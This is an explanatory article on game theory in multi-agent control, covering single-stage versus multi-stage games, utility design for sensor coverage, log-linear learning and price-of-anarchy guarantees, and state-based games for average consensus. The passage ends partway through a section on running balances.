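# Single-stage games with known utilities and multi-stage games in multi-agent control

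## What it means for a game to have one stage and known utilities

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other decision makers choose. For example, a commuter's travel time depends on which roads other commuters take. Control engineering deals with devices that measure something and act on the measurement, such as autopilots and power regulators. Engineers can use game theory when many devices, such as robots, sensors, vehicles or batteries, share a task and no central computer directs them. Each device decides for itself on partial information, and the performance of the whole system depends on how their decisions combine. Treating the devices as players in a game lets engineers draw on decades of theory about decision makers with separate objectives. Much of this work uses the simplest kind of game, in which each player chooses once and every player's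 objective is fixed and known.

### Agents, actions and utilities

*Game theory, learning, and control systems* (Shamma, 2019) defines a game by a set of agents (usually called players in game theory), with a set of actions and a utility function for each agent. Agent i's utility function gives a number, Uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), for every combination of actions that the n agents could take, and agent i prefers combinations with a higher number. Agent i's best action depends on what the other agents do, because their actions are also inputs to its utility function.

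Suppose two warehouse robots must each use either a wide or a narrow aisle for the next hour, and they get in each other's way if they pick the same one. The table shows deliveries per hour, with robot A's number first and robot B's second.

| | B takes the wide aisle | B takes the narrow aisle |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the wide aisle** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **A takes the narrow aisle** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

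A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. If a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i, the condition is that, for every agent i and every alternative action bᵢ,

Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The game has three equilibria. In the first, A takes the wide aisle and B takes the narrow one. A would drop from five deliveries to one by switching, and B from three to two. In the second, they swap aisles. In the third, each robot chooses at random, taking the wide aisle with probability 0.8. Each then averages 2.6 deliveries, fewer than either robot makes in the first two equilibria. Both robots taking the wide aisle is not an equilibrium, because either could switch to the narrow one and make three deliveries instead of two.

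Even this four-cell table has three equilibria, and nothing in it determines which robot should get the wide aisle. Shamma lists this among the known weaknesses of the equilibrium concept, along with how intractable computing an equilibrium can be in large games. The definition also doesn't explain how agents would reach an equilibrium.

### Three separate assumptions

The aisle game as described has one stage. The robots choose, the deliveries follow, and the model ends. The utilities in its table are fixed and known. Writers often make these three assumptions together, but any of them can fail while the others hold. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, each bidder acts once and places a fixed value on the item, but does not know the other bidders' values.

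The word "known" needs the most care because it does not specify who knows the utilities. A system's designer may know them from writing them. An agent may know its own utility function as a formula, or it may see only the value it receives after acting. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) describes utility in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) as unknown to the agent beforehand, even though an engineer will often have programmed the reward. The paper also points out that a robot's estimate of an action's utility will be inexact because of factors such as sensor noise and changes in the environment.

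Whether the agents know one another's utilities is a separate question. The textbook chapter *Preliminaries*, from Princeton University Press, lists four things that a lone decision maker must know: the possible actions, the possible outcomes, how actions lead to outcomes, and its own preferences. In a game of complete information, every agent also knows all this about every other agent. Distributed control often requires much less. Robot A can find its best reply from its own payoffs in the table and an observation of where B went, without knowing what B is trying to achieve.

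### Repeated, dynamic and Markov games

A repeated game drops the assumption of one stage and changes nothing else. The robots face the same table every hour and remember what happened before. Each now cares about a sum over the hours,

Uᵢ(a(0)) + δUᵢ(a(1)) + δ²Uᵢ(a(2)) + …,

where a(t) is the combination of actions in hour t and δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next hour counts relative to the present one. Memory opens up arrangements that a single hour has no room for. The robots could take turns in the wide aisle and average four deliveries each, or one could hold the other to an agreement by threatening to block the aisle later.

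In a dynamic game, the actions in one stage also change the conditions of the next. If the narrow aisle is steep and drains the battery, a robot that takes it this hour starts the next hour with less charge and may then be too slow to make three deliveries there. The state s is the charge in the two batteries, and the utility becomes a function Uᵢ(s, a) of the state and the actions a. A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a dynamic game in which the next state is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in the early 1950s. An agent in such a game needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and it matters whether the agent fixes its plan at the start (open loop) or reacts to the state as it goes (feedback).

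A utility function can stay fixed while the state changes. The narrow aisle is worth less to a robot with a flat battery, but only s has changed, not the function Uᵢ(s, a). The function itself changes if the warehouse manager decides at noon that the robots should save energy instead of maximising deliveries. A modeller who knew how likely the manager was to do that could add the manager's instructions to the state and treat the utility function as fixed. Without that knowledge, the assumption of unchanging utilities fails.

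Every game can be formally treated as having one stage. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the standard conversion, in which each agent chooses a complete strategy for the whole multi-stage game before play begins, and that strategy counts as its single action. However, the number of strategies grows rapidly with the number of stages. If the two robots meet twice, a strategy has to specify a first choice and a reply to each of the four possible results, so each robot has 32 strategies. With three meetings, each has more than two million. The conversion is useful for proving theorems, but it does not make a multi-stage problem any smaller.

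*Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introductory text, offers a more practical shortcut. Many situations are a series of single-shot games even though they seem to need a multi-stage model. The warehouse would be one of them if the batteries recharged fully every hour and neither robot took into account its effect on the other's later choices.

### Designed and inherited utilities

Whether the utilities are fixed and known depends largely on where they came from. Economists study people and firms that already have their own aims, whereas engineers who program a fleet of machines design the decision makers themselves, a difference Gopalakrishnan (2010) stresses in *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control*. In Gopalakrishnan's model of resource allocation, the engineer is given the agents, their possible actions and a measure of how well the whole system performs, and then designs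 the agents' utilities.

In the warehouse, the deliveries in the table are physical facts, but the engineer does not have to make each robot pursue its own deliveries. If both robots receive the total as their utility, each gets 8 whenever they use different aisles, 4 when they share the wide one and 2 when they share the narrow one. This removes the conflict over the wide aisle without changing the aisles. Researchers in utility design look for formulas of this kind that also work with hundreds of agents and local information. They usually want a game in which agents can find an equilibrium (potential games are the preferred class) and in which the equilibria are nearly as good as the best possible outcome. The price of anarchy measures how the equilibria compare with that outcome.

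Two of the three assumptions are easy to satisfy when utilities are designed. The designer knows the formula because they wrote it, and it stays fixed until someone rewrites it. But the values it produces can still be unknown. In Shamma's example of distributed control, a group of mobile sensors explores an unfamiliar area, and the engineer can write "maximise the ground covered" without knowing what the ground is like.

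Inherited utilities lack this advantage. Shamma calls the engineer's use of game theory prescriptive, because it specifies how devices should act, and contrasts it with descriptive work that models how people decide. Some systems need both approaches. An engineer can choose an autonomous car's utility but has to estimate those of the human drivers who share the road. Electricity networks also depend on people, since households will shift their consumption only if the incentive is good enough.

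### Stages and learning iterations

The most common confusion in this area concerns time. Game-theoretic control is full of algorithms that run for hundreds of steps, and it is natural to conclude that the game must have hundreds of stages. Usually it does not. The steps belong to a learning rule, the procedure by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed so far. Shamma writes the general form as

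aᵢ(t) ∼ LR[Iᵢ(t); Uᵢ(·)].

Here aᵢ(t) is agent i's action at time t, Iᵢ(t) is the information the agent has gathered by then, and LR is the learning rule. The symbol ∼ means that the agent may draw its action at random from probabilities the rule produces. In one rule that Shamma mentions, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the utility that action has earned so far. A robot that has made eight deliveries by the wide aisle and two by the narrow one would take the wide aisle next with probability 0.8.

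The action and the information are indexed by t in this formula, but the utility function Uᵢ is not. It is the same function at every step, and its value depends only on the agents' current actions. A learning rule can therefore search a single-stage game for any number of steps. Shamma, like many writers, calls the time steps "stages", and this double use of the word causes much of the confusion. "Iteration" is a clearer word for a step of the learning rule.

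Suppose the robots start together in the wide aisle and each responds to the other's last choice. If they revise one at a time, A moves to the narrow aisle, B has no reason to move, and they reach an equilibrium after one change. If they revise simultaneously, both move to the narrow aisle, then both move back, and the cycle repeats forever. The table is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the learning rule.

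A rule that uses the whole past does not add stages either, because past choices do not change the numbers in the table. In fictitious play, each agent counts how often the other has chosen each action and makes the best reply to those frequencies. Two identical robots that start together in the wide aisle and revise simultaneously will always pick the same aisle as each other. Their frequencies settle at 80 per cent wide and 20 per cent narrow, which matches the random equilibrium, but they average only 1.8 deliveries instead of the equilibrium's 2.6 because they collide every time.

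This can be hard to see from inside the system. A robot that was earning five deliveries in the wide aisle may suddenly earn two because the other robot has moved in. Shamma says learning in games differs from ordinary learning because the environment contains other learners, so it shifts even when the task stays the same. Depending on the game and the learning rule, the result can range from convergence to chaos.

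Iterations become stages if the robots drive down the aisles at every iteration and each delivery counts, because they are then playing a repeated game. If their computers instead exchange messages and settle the matter before anything moves, only the final choice has consequences. The single-stage analysis still describes robots in a repeated game if they are myopic, meaning that they respond to current payoffs and ignore how their choices affect later rounds. A robot with more foresight could exploit a myopic one. If A stayed in the wide aisle whatever happened, B would move to the narrow aisle, and A would make five deliveries an hour from then on. An engineer who programs both robots can prevent this, but cannot control a rival company's software or a human driver.

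The boundary between single-stage and multi-stage games also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the game. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, note that an agent's policy may depend on its own earlier actions, and that adding a state to the game can represent this dependence. The memory of those actions is then part of the game instead of the learning rule.

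### How much of game-theoretic control has this form

Yang writes in a survey that, from the standpoint of control, most research in game theory has concentrated on "single-stage games with fixed, known agent utilities", with communication networks and task allocation as examples. This sweeping claim has little support, since Yang gives no count of the literature and cites only one source. That source, *STP* (Browning, Bruce and colleagues, 2005), presents a control architecture for robot soccer teams. The robots carry out sequences of coordinated actions to make later opportunities more likely, so the approach doesn't fit the single-stage description well.

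The claim is too broad as a statement about control in general. In *Game Theory and Control*, Marden and Shamma (2018) identify three topics in which game theory has played a significant role. The first is distributed control with a designed game, which fits Yang's description well. The second is team games, where several controllers share a goal and the difficulty is that they have different information. The third is zero-sum games between a controller and a hostile environment, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

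Pursuit and evasion is the classic zero-sum case. A pursuer tries to catch an evader, each move changes their positions, and those positions determine which moves are worth making next. Robust control has a similar structure. The engineer wants a controller that copes with disturbances and model errors, and imagines an opponent who picks the worst ones. As a precaution, the engineer gives this opponent the exact opposite of the controller's utility, even though a disturbance such as wind has no aims. In both problems the utilities are fixed and known by construction, but the assumption of one stage fails. Yang's phrase obscures this by bundling the assumptions together.

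Multi-stage games are not a recent addition either. In *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, Zhu and Başar (2024) credit Richard Bellman and Rufus Isaacs, both of the RAND Corporation, with extending game theory to decisions over many stages. Isaacs developed differential games, which are dynamic games in continuous time, and published a book on them in 1965. Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder later wrote the textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, which Yang cites a paragraph after making the claim. In a history of the field, Başar (2026) lists a book series, a journal founded in 2011 and a two-volume handbook from 2018. Başar (2024) calls stochastic dynamic game theory an appropriate framework for robotics, drones and smart grids. He helped build the field and is not a neutral judge of its importance, but a field with its own journal and handbook is too large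 to ignore.

Yang's description does fit the work in which engineers write utilities for many cooperating devices. Gopalakrishnan's examples include channel access in wireless networks, power control and the placement of sensors. One reason to model such problems with a single stage is that they already have so many agents. With 30 agents and two actions each, a full table for one agent's utility has more than a billion entries. In *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) avoid this by letting each agent's utility depend only on its neighbours in a network, and they show how to compute approximate equilibria efficiently when the network is a tree. They restrict the method to one-stage games and leave multi-stage games to a separate literature. A single-stage model also loses little for sensors that will settle into position and stay there, provided that their final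 arrangement matters far more than the moves that led to it.

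## Sensor coverage: utilities written by the designer

The case for a single-stage model is strong when one engineer programs a whole team of sensors. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives the example of drones that monitor the edge of a wildfire, each deciding where to look from little more than its own view of the ground. In the paper's model, each area r has a value vᵣ, and each sensor has a list of options, which are sets of areas it could watch. The welfare W(a) of an arrangement a is the total value of the areas that at least one sensor watches, so a second sensor on the same area adds nothing.

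The designer gives every sensor a utility of the form

Uᵢ(a) = Σ vᵣ f(kᵣ).

The sum runs over the areas that sensor i covers, kᵣ is the number of sensors covering area r, and f(kᵣ) is the fraction of the area's value that each of them receives. The designer chooses only f, and must do so in advance, knowing the largest possible number of sensors but not the areas, their values or which sensors can reach them. Once deployed, each sensor can compute its utility from the values of the areas within reach and the number of other sensors covering each one.

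The utilities are therefore known and fixed, and the game has one stage because only the final arrangement counts.

### Paying sensors for what they add

A marginal-contribution utility pays each sensor the amount that the system gains from its presence:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a₋ᵢ),

where W(a₋ᵢ) is the welfare with sensor i switched off. For coverage, this means that f(1) = 1 and f(k) = 0 for any larger k. A sensor that watches an area alone earns the area's full value, and sensors that share an area earn nothing from it.

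If sensor i is off, it makes no difference which areas it would have watched. The second term therefore stays the same when sensor i changes its action, and its utility changes by exactly as much as W does. This makes the game a potential game. In general, a potential game is one with a single function Φ, the potential, such that for every agent i, any two of its actions aᵢ and bᵢ, and any actions of the others,

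Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

One function tracks every agent's gains, even though the agents have different utilities. With marginal contributions, that function is total coverage.

Suppose the sensors revise their choices one at a time and move only when they gain by it. Every move raises the potential, so the team can never return to an earlier arrangement. Because there are finitely many arrangements, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no sensor gains by moving alone. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this theorem to Monderer and Shapley, who introduced potential games in 1996. The theorem depends on the agents taking turns. The two warehouse robots were also playing a potential game, but they cycled forever when both revised at once.

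The theorem does not establish how good the equilibrium will be. For example, suppose there are three areas, where a and b are worth 1 each and c is worth 0. Sensor 1 can watch a or b, and sensor 2 can watch a or c. The table shows sensor 1's utility, then sensor 2's, with the total coverage in brackets.

| | Sensor 2 watches a | Sensor 2 watches c |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor 1 watches a** | 0, 0 (1) | 1, 0 (1) |
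| **Sensor 1 watches b** | 1, 1 (2) | 1, 0 (1) |

The best arrangement puts sensor 1 on b and sensor 2 on a, for a coverage of 2. But sensor 1 on a and sensor 2 on c is also an equilibrium, with a coverage of only 1. Sensor 1 would earn the same on b as on a, and sensor 2 would earn nothing on a because sensor 1 is already there. The price of anarchy, which is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare, is therefore 1/2.

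The problem remains without the tie between a and b. If b were worth 0.99 and c were worth 0.01, each sensor would lose by moving, and coverage would be 1.01 out of a possible 1.99. Using total coverage as both sensors' utility doesn't help either, since neither can raise it by moving alone. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) also put the price of anarchy for that choice at 0.5 in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, an earlier version of their work.

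When each sensor's utility is its marginal contribution, every equilibrium covers at least half as much value as the best arrangement. Each area that the best arrangement covers and an equilibrium a misses is part of some sensor's option in the best arrangement. If that sensor switched to the option, its utility would be at least the value of the missed areas in it. Because the sensor does not gain by switching, its current utility must already be at least that much. The sensors' utilities add up to at most W(a), the total value covered at a, since an area counts toward a sensor's utility only if that sensor watches it alone. The missed areas are therefore worth at most W(a), and the best arrangement is worth at most 2W(a).

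### Log-linear learning

One-at-a-time improvement stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. Log-linear learning adds randomness so that the sensors can leave a poor equilibrium. At each step, one sensor chosen at random updates its action while the others keep theirs. It picks action aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(βUᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 all its actions are equally likely, and at large β it nearly always picks a best reply.

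In a potential game, the long-run probability of each arrangement x under this rule is proportional to exp(βΦ(x)). When two arrangements x and y differ only in sensor i's action, the chance of moving from x to y, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp(βUᵢ(y) − βUᵢ(x)). Because the game has a potential, this equals exp(βΦ(y) − βΦ(x)). If the probabilities of x and y are already proportional to exp(βΦ), moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x, so the probabilities don't change.

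In the three-area example, the best arrangement has a potential of 2 and the other three have a potential of 1. In the long run, the sensors therefore spend a fraction e^β/(e^β + 3) of their time in the best arrangement, which is 25 per cent at β = 0, 71 per cent at β = 2 and 98 per cent at β = 5. From the poor equilibrium, sensor 1 moves to b on half of its turns, and at β = 5 sensor 2 then almost always takes a. Once they are in the best arrangement, each sensor leaves it on fewer than one in a hundred of its turns.

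The sensors can take a long time to reach the best arrangement. A high β makes that arrangement more likely in the long run, but it also makes the sensors less likely to accept the temporary losses needed to leave a poor one. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first bound on the number of steps that holds for potential games in general. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. They argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly best arrangement is an NP-complete problem.

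Ten sensors with four options each have about a million arrangements. Suppose exactly one is best, the next best falls short by a tenth of the potential's range, and the designer wants to be within a tenth of the best on average. Even for this small problem, the bound exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. It is a worst-case guarantee, so real runs may be far shorter, but it doesn't help someone who needs drones in place within minutes.

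Games with more structure allow guarantees of much faster convergence. In *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, Borowski and Marden (2015) modified log-linear learning for games in which the agents fall into a few populations and utilities depend only on each population's aggregate behaviour. The modified algorithm's worst-case convergence time is roughly linear in the number of agents. A sensor coverage game would qualify only if the sensors were largely interchangeable, which they are not when each can reach different areas.

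### Raising the guarantee

The poor equilibrium in the example exists because sensor 2 gets no utility from joining sensor 1 on area a. Suppose the designer instead sets f(2) = 1/2, so that two sensors sharing an area each get half the area's value, even though one duplicates the other's work. Sensor 2 now gains by moving to a. This cuts sensor 1's utility there from 1 to 1/2, so sensor 1 moves to b, and the only remaining equilibrium is the best arrangement.

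For two sensors, f(2) = 1/2 is the best choice and guarantees 2/3 of the best possible coverage. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, studied the problem for any number of agents. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions*, credit Gairing with proving that the best achievable guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. With up to ten sensors, the optimal fractions for each sensor begin f(1) = 1, f(2) = 0.418, f(3) = 0.254 and f(4) = 0.180. Equal shares, with f(k) = 1/k, do worse as teams grow, guaranteeing 10/19 of the best coverage for ten sensors and close to 1/2 for very large teams.

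A central computer with complete information could not guarantee more than 1 − 1/e either, unless it had a very long time to compute or P = NP. Letting the sensors decide locally therefore doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee, provided that they reach an equilibrium.

However, under the rule with the higher guarantee, the best arrangement may not be an equilibrium. Suppose that two sensors each have a private area worth 1 and can both reach a shared area worth 2.1. With f(2) = 1/2, each sensor gets 1.05 if both watch the shared area, which is more than the 1 it would get from its private area. Both therefore watch it, for a coverage of 2.1. The best arrangement sends one of them to its private area and covers 3.1, but that sensor would gain by returning. With marginal contributions, it would get nothing by returning, so the best arrangement is an equilibrium.

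The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the best possible outcome. When each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to coverage, the price of stability has its ideal value of 1 in every coverage game, because the potential is coverage itself and any arrangement that maximises the potential is an equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that a designer who raises the guarantee for the worst equilibrium must accept a lower guarantee for the best one. If the worst equilibrium is to reach 60 per cent of the best coverage in every game, the guarantee for the best equilibrium can be no higher than 75 per cent. The highest possible guarantee for the worst equilibrium is 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, and the guarantee for the best equilibrium is then also 1 − 1/e.

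This trade-off applies when sensors have information only about the areas within their own reach. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that if sensors also have one more piece of information, roughly the value of the most valuable uncovered area, a designer can write utilities that guarantee 1 − 1/e of optimal performance at the worst equilibrium and optimal performance at the best. The sensors would have to keep passing this information around the network.

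### Finding the best utilities by linear programming

Two cameras on the same area are often better than one, since either may miss something. To allow for this, let w(k) be the value that k sensors obtain from an area worth 1. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) showed how to find the best f for any such w with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

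The program has to protect against the worst of infinitely many possible games, but few of their details matter. It is enough to give each sensor two options, namely what it does at the worst equilibrium and what it does in the best arrangement. Each area then has three relevant counts. Let p sensors watch it only at the equilibrium, q only in the best arrangement, and s in both. Every possible combination of the counts gives one inequality,

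w(q + s) + p f(p + s) − q f(p + s + 1) ≤ μ w(p + s),

and the program looks for the f that allows the smallest μ. The resulting guarantee is 1/μ. For n agents, there are n + 1 unknowns and a number of inequalities that grows with n².

For coverage with two sensors and f(1) = 1, two of these inequalities determine the answer. An area that one sensor watches at the equilibrium and the other watches in the best arrangement requires μ ≥ 2 − f(2). An area that both watch at the equilibrium and only one watches in the best arrangement requires μ ≥ 1 + f(2). When f(2) is small, a sensor can keep others away from an area that they should take over, as in the three-area example, while a large f(2) encourages crowding. The two lower bounds are equal at f(2) = 1/2, which gives μ = 3/2 and the guarantee of 2/3.

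Chandan and colleagues later found a formula for all cases in which each additional agent adds no more than the one before. The guarantee is 1 − c/e, where the curvature c measures how far the last agent's contribution falls below the first's:

c = 1 − (w(n) − w(n − 1))/w(1).

In pure coverage, the last agent adds nothing, so c = 1 and the guarantee is again 1 − 1/e. If there are five sensors and each independently detects an event in its area with probability 0.3, the fifth sensor on an area still adds about a quarter as much as the first, so c is about 0.76 and well-chosen utilities guarantee at least 72 per cent.

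### Sensors that cannot see one another

So far, every sensor has been able to count the others on the areas within its reach, but in practice a radio may fail or an adversary may jam it. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, extended the linear program to teams in which each agent observes only some of the others. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, then proved that in coverage problems, if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no choice of utilities can guarantee more than 1/2, so the improvement over marginal contributions is lost.

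The three-area example shows why. Suppose that sensor 1 cannot see sensor 2. Sensor 1 then gets the same utility from areas a and b whatever sensor 2 does, so it gains nothing by leaving a. Depending on f, sensor 2 watches either a or c, and coverage is 1 in both cases. Setting f(2) = 1/2 worked before only because sensor 1 could detect sensor 2 in a and move.

Further gaps can lower the guarantee more. Singh and Brown call an agent blind if it observes nobody but others can observe it, and isolated if nobody can observe it either. If κ agents in a team of n are blind or isolated, and the rest can observe everyone except the isolated ones, the guarantee is at most the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n. For a team of ten drones with three blind, that limit is 1/4. Marginal contributions achieve the limit whenever at least one agent is blind, which the 2025 paper found numerically and the 2026 paper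 proved. The pattern of the gaps also matters. In games that have an equilibrium without random choices, marginal contributions still guarantee 1/2 if at least one agent in every pair can observe the other, however many one-way gaps there are.

Coverage is unusually fragile because a second sensor on an area adds nothing. Singh and Brown also calculated guarantees for teams in which k agents on an area produce k^d times its value, with d between 0 and 1. At d = 0.75, the guarantee stays above 1/2 even if every agent is blind. They found that the utilities that are best with full information remain nearly optimal when agents lose sight of one another. A designer who can't predict which radios will fail could therefore use those utilities, although the evidence is numerical and covers only certain patterns of failure.

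Singh and Brown proved, however, that agents can ignore one another completely and still achieve the best possible guarantee when each additional agent adds at least as much as the one before, as when several robots are needed to lift a heavy load. If w(1) = 1, this guarantee is n/w(n). Losing communication therefore does not lower the guarantee, but only because the guarantee is already poor. If k robots produce k² times the value of one, the guarantee for a team of five is 1/5.

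### Why designers assume a single stage

The strongest argument for the single-stage model is that, as Chandan and colleagues stress, designers can choose the utilities separately from the learning rule. A price-of-anarchy guarantee applies to any rule that reaches an equilibrium, so an engineer can replace a slow rule with a faster one without repeating the analysis.

This separation is incomplete, because the best choice of utilities depends on the learning rule. A designer whose learning rule stops at the first equilibrium it finds should prefer Gairing's utilities, which limit how bad that equilibrium can be. Log-linear learning favours the arrangement with the highest potential, and the potential is sure to match coverage only when the utilities are marginal contributions. In the example with the shared area worth 2.1, setting f(2) = 1/2 gives a potential of 3.15 when both sensors choose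 that area and 3.1 when they split up, so log-linear learning would steer them towards choosing the same area.

The separation also helps little if no rule reaches an equilibrium in time. Paccagnan and colleagues note that finding one can be PLS-complete in these games, meaning as hard as a large class of local search problems with no known fast solution. Chandan and colleagues' guarantees offer a partial solution because they also cover coarse correlated equilibria, which existing algorithms can find efficiently. In this looser kind of equilibrium, agents' choices are random and may depend on one another.

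Potential games also guarantee an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when agents lack information. Suppose three sensors can each watch either of two equally valuable areas. Sensor 1 sees only sensor 2, sensor 2 sees only sensor 3, and sensor 3 sees only sensor 1. If utilities are marginal contributions, each sensor gets a higher utility by watching a different area from the sensor it sees. With only two areas, all three cannot do this at once, so at least one can always gain by switching. If they start spread across both areas and move one at a time, both areas stay covered even without an equilibrium, although the constant switching might drain batteries. Singh and Brown suggest that in such cases, studying where learning rules lead in the long run may be more relevant than studying equilibria.

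Another reason is that designers can calculate worst-case performance before deployment, without knowing the terrain. The linear program makes this practical when welfare is a sum over areas and depends only on how many agents choose each one. The program becomes unwieldy when agents differ in what they can observe. If no two agents share a position in the information network, the number of inequalities is 4ⁿ, about a million for ten agents and a trillion for twenty. The guarantee also covers only the arrangement the sensors settle into, not what they miss before then. Some tasks, such as getting sensors to agree on the average of their readings, can require agents to carry a state from one step to the next.

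A single-stage model can be accurate even in a changing world if the agents settle much faster than the world changes. Singh and Brown make this point about communication networks that change slowly compared with the agents' actions, and Borowski and Marden showed that their modified rule stays fast while agents join and leave. If the fire's edge takes an hour to shift noticeably, drones that settle in a minute can solve a new single-stage game each time it moves. But if log-linear learning also takes an hour, the drones will always be adapting to an earlier position of the fire. Potential-game methods for control were at first restricted to static environments, according to *Potential game based cooperative control in dynamic environments*, which extends them to tracking a moving target and covering unknown, changing terrain.

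Finding the best arrangement quickly does not solve the problem when the drones change the conditions themselves, as the warehouse robots did by draining their batteries. The best arrangement for current conditions can then be a poor choice overall. Potential games with changing states can represent this effect, but they are not single-stage games.

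## Average consensus: a task that needs a state

The quality of an arrangement in a coverage game depends only on where the sensors end up, whereas the right outcome in average consensus also depends on the agents' starting values. Each agent i starts with a number vᵢ(0), which might be a measurement, a position or a belief about some event, and communicates only with its neighbours in a network. All the agents must settle on the mean of the starting numbers. If four thermometers in a line read 20, 0, 0 and 0, they should all finish at 5, even though the fourth can communicate only with the third.

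The agents therefore have to agree, and their numbers have to add up to the same total as at the start. The second requirement is a coupled constraint, meaning it restricts the agents' choices jointly, including those of agents who never communicate.

Agreement alone is easy to achieve with a single-stage game. Suppose each agent's cost, the negative of its utility, is the sum of its squared differences from its neighbours:

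Jᵢ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

*Potential Games for Distributed Constrained Consensus* (2020) proves that the only equilibria of a potential game of this kind are states in which the agents agree. But any common value is an equilibrium, so four thermometers at 300 are in equilibrium, and so are four at 5. In *Designing Games to Handle Coupled Constraints*, Li and Marden (2010) point out that forbidding the agents to change the total doesn't help. No agent could then change its number alone, so every set of numbers with the right total would be an equilibrium, whether or not the agents agreed.

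The standard consensus algorithm takes another route. At each step, every agent moves towards its neighbours:

vᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t − 1) + ε Σ (vⱼ(t − 1) − vᵢ(t − 1)).

Whatever one agent gains from a neighbour, the neighbour loses, so the total stays the same. With ε = 1/4, the thermometers go from 20, 0, 0, 0 to 15, 5, 0, 0. The total stays the same only if all the agents update together and have accurate information. If the second thermometer misses the first step, the numbers become 15, 0, 0, 0, and the agents will eventually agree on 3.75 if nothing else goes wrong.

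Each of these steps also slightly reduces the squared differences. A single-stage game can therefore lead to the mean, but only under one particular learning rule that runs without faults. The equilibrium condition does not single out the mean, so the designer can no longer freely change the learning rule, a freedom that made coverage games attractive.

### Why no local cost is enough

Li and Marden (2011) proved in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design* that no single cost formula, used by every agent in every network, can make the mean the only equilibrium. The result covers formulas that use only the current and starting numbers of an agent and its neighbours.

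Their proof compares a network of four agents with a network of five. The four form a line, like the thermometers that start at 20, 0, 0 and 0. The five can form a line that starts at 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 5 in the line of four and 4 in the line of five, but every agent in the longer line has the same local view as some agent in the shorter one.

| Agent in the line of five | Its starting number | Its neighbours' starting numbers | Agent with the same view in the line of four |
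|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 and 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the formula works, the line of four must be in equilibrium when all its agents are at 5, so none of them can lower its cost by moving. When all the agents in the line of five are at 5, each has the same information and the same cost as its counterpart in the line of four, so none of them can lower its cost by moving either. The line of five is therefore also in equilibrium at 5, but the correct answer there is 4.

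Telling the agents how many there are would not help. A line of four that starts at 20, 0, 0 and 20 has a mean of 10. But each of its agents has the same view as agent 1 or agent 2 in the original line of four, so having all agents at 5 is an equilibrium there too.

Giving each agent its own formula, written for one particular network, also fails. The earlier line that starts at 20, 0, 0 and 0 is a counterexample. If agent 1 had started at 40, the mean would have been 10, so agents 3 and 4, who cannot see agent 1, must have no reason to leave 10. If agent 4 had started at 20, the mean would also have been 10, so the same holds for agents 1 and 2, who cannot see agent 4. All four agents at 10 is therefore an equilibrium, even though the actual mean is 5. Once the agents agree, the starting numbers cannot be recovered from the current ones, and no agent can see all the starting numbers.

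The same difficulty can arise without coupled constraints. *Distributed Optimization in Power Networks and General Multi-agent Systems* (Li, 2013) gives a similar proof for six agents in a line who each choose a number from their own range and must bring the total as close to zero as possible. Li changes one agent's range, which most of the others cannot see. An equilibrium of the original problem then remains an equilibrium in the new one, where it gives a total of 7/11 although the agents could achieve 2/11. Many other objectives allow local utilities, and *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for utilities based on local information to produce a potential game whose potential is the system's objective.

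### Adding a running balance

Li and Marden's remedy is a state-based game. It has a state x, costs Jᵢ(x, a) that depend on the state as well as the actions, and a fixed rule f that gives the next state:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), a(t)).

This is a simplified Markov game with no chance in its transitions. At each step, the agents look only at their present costs.

The 2010 version is the simplest. The state consists of each agent's number vᵢ and a balance bᵢ, which starts at zero and records how far the agent has departed from the original total. In each step, an agent can change its number by some amount v̂ᵢ and pass part of its balance to its neighbours. If all agents count equally, the updates are

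vᵢ ← vᵢ + v̂ᵢ

bᵢ ← bᵢ − v̂ᵢ + (balance received) − (balance passed on).

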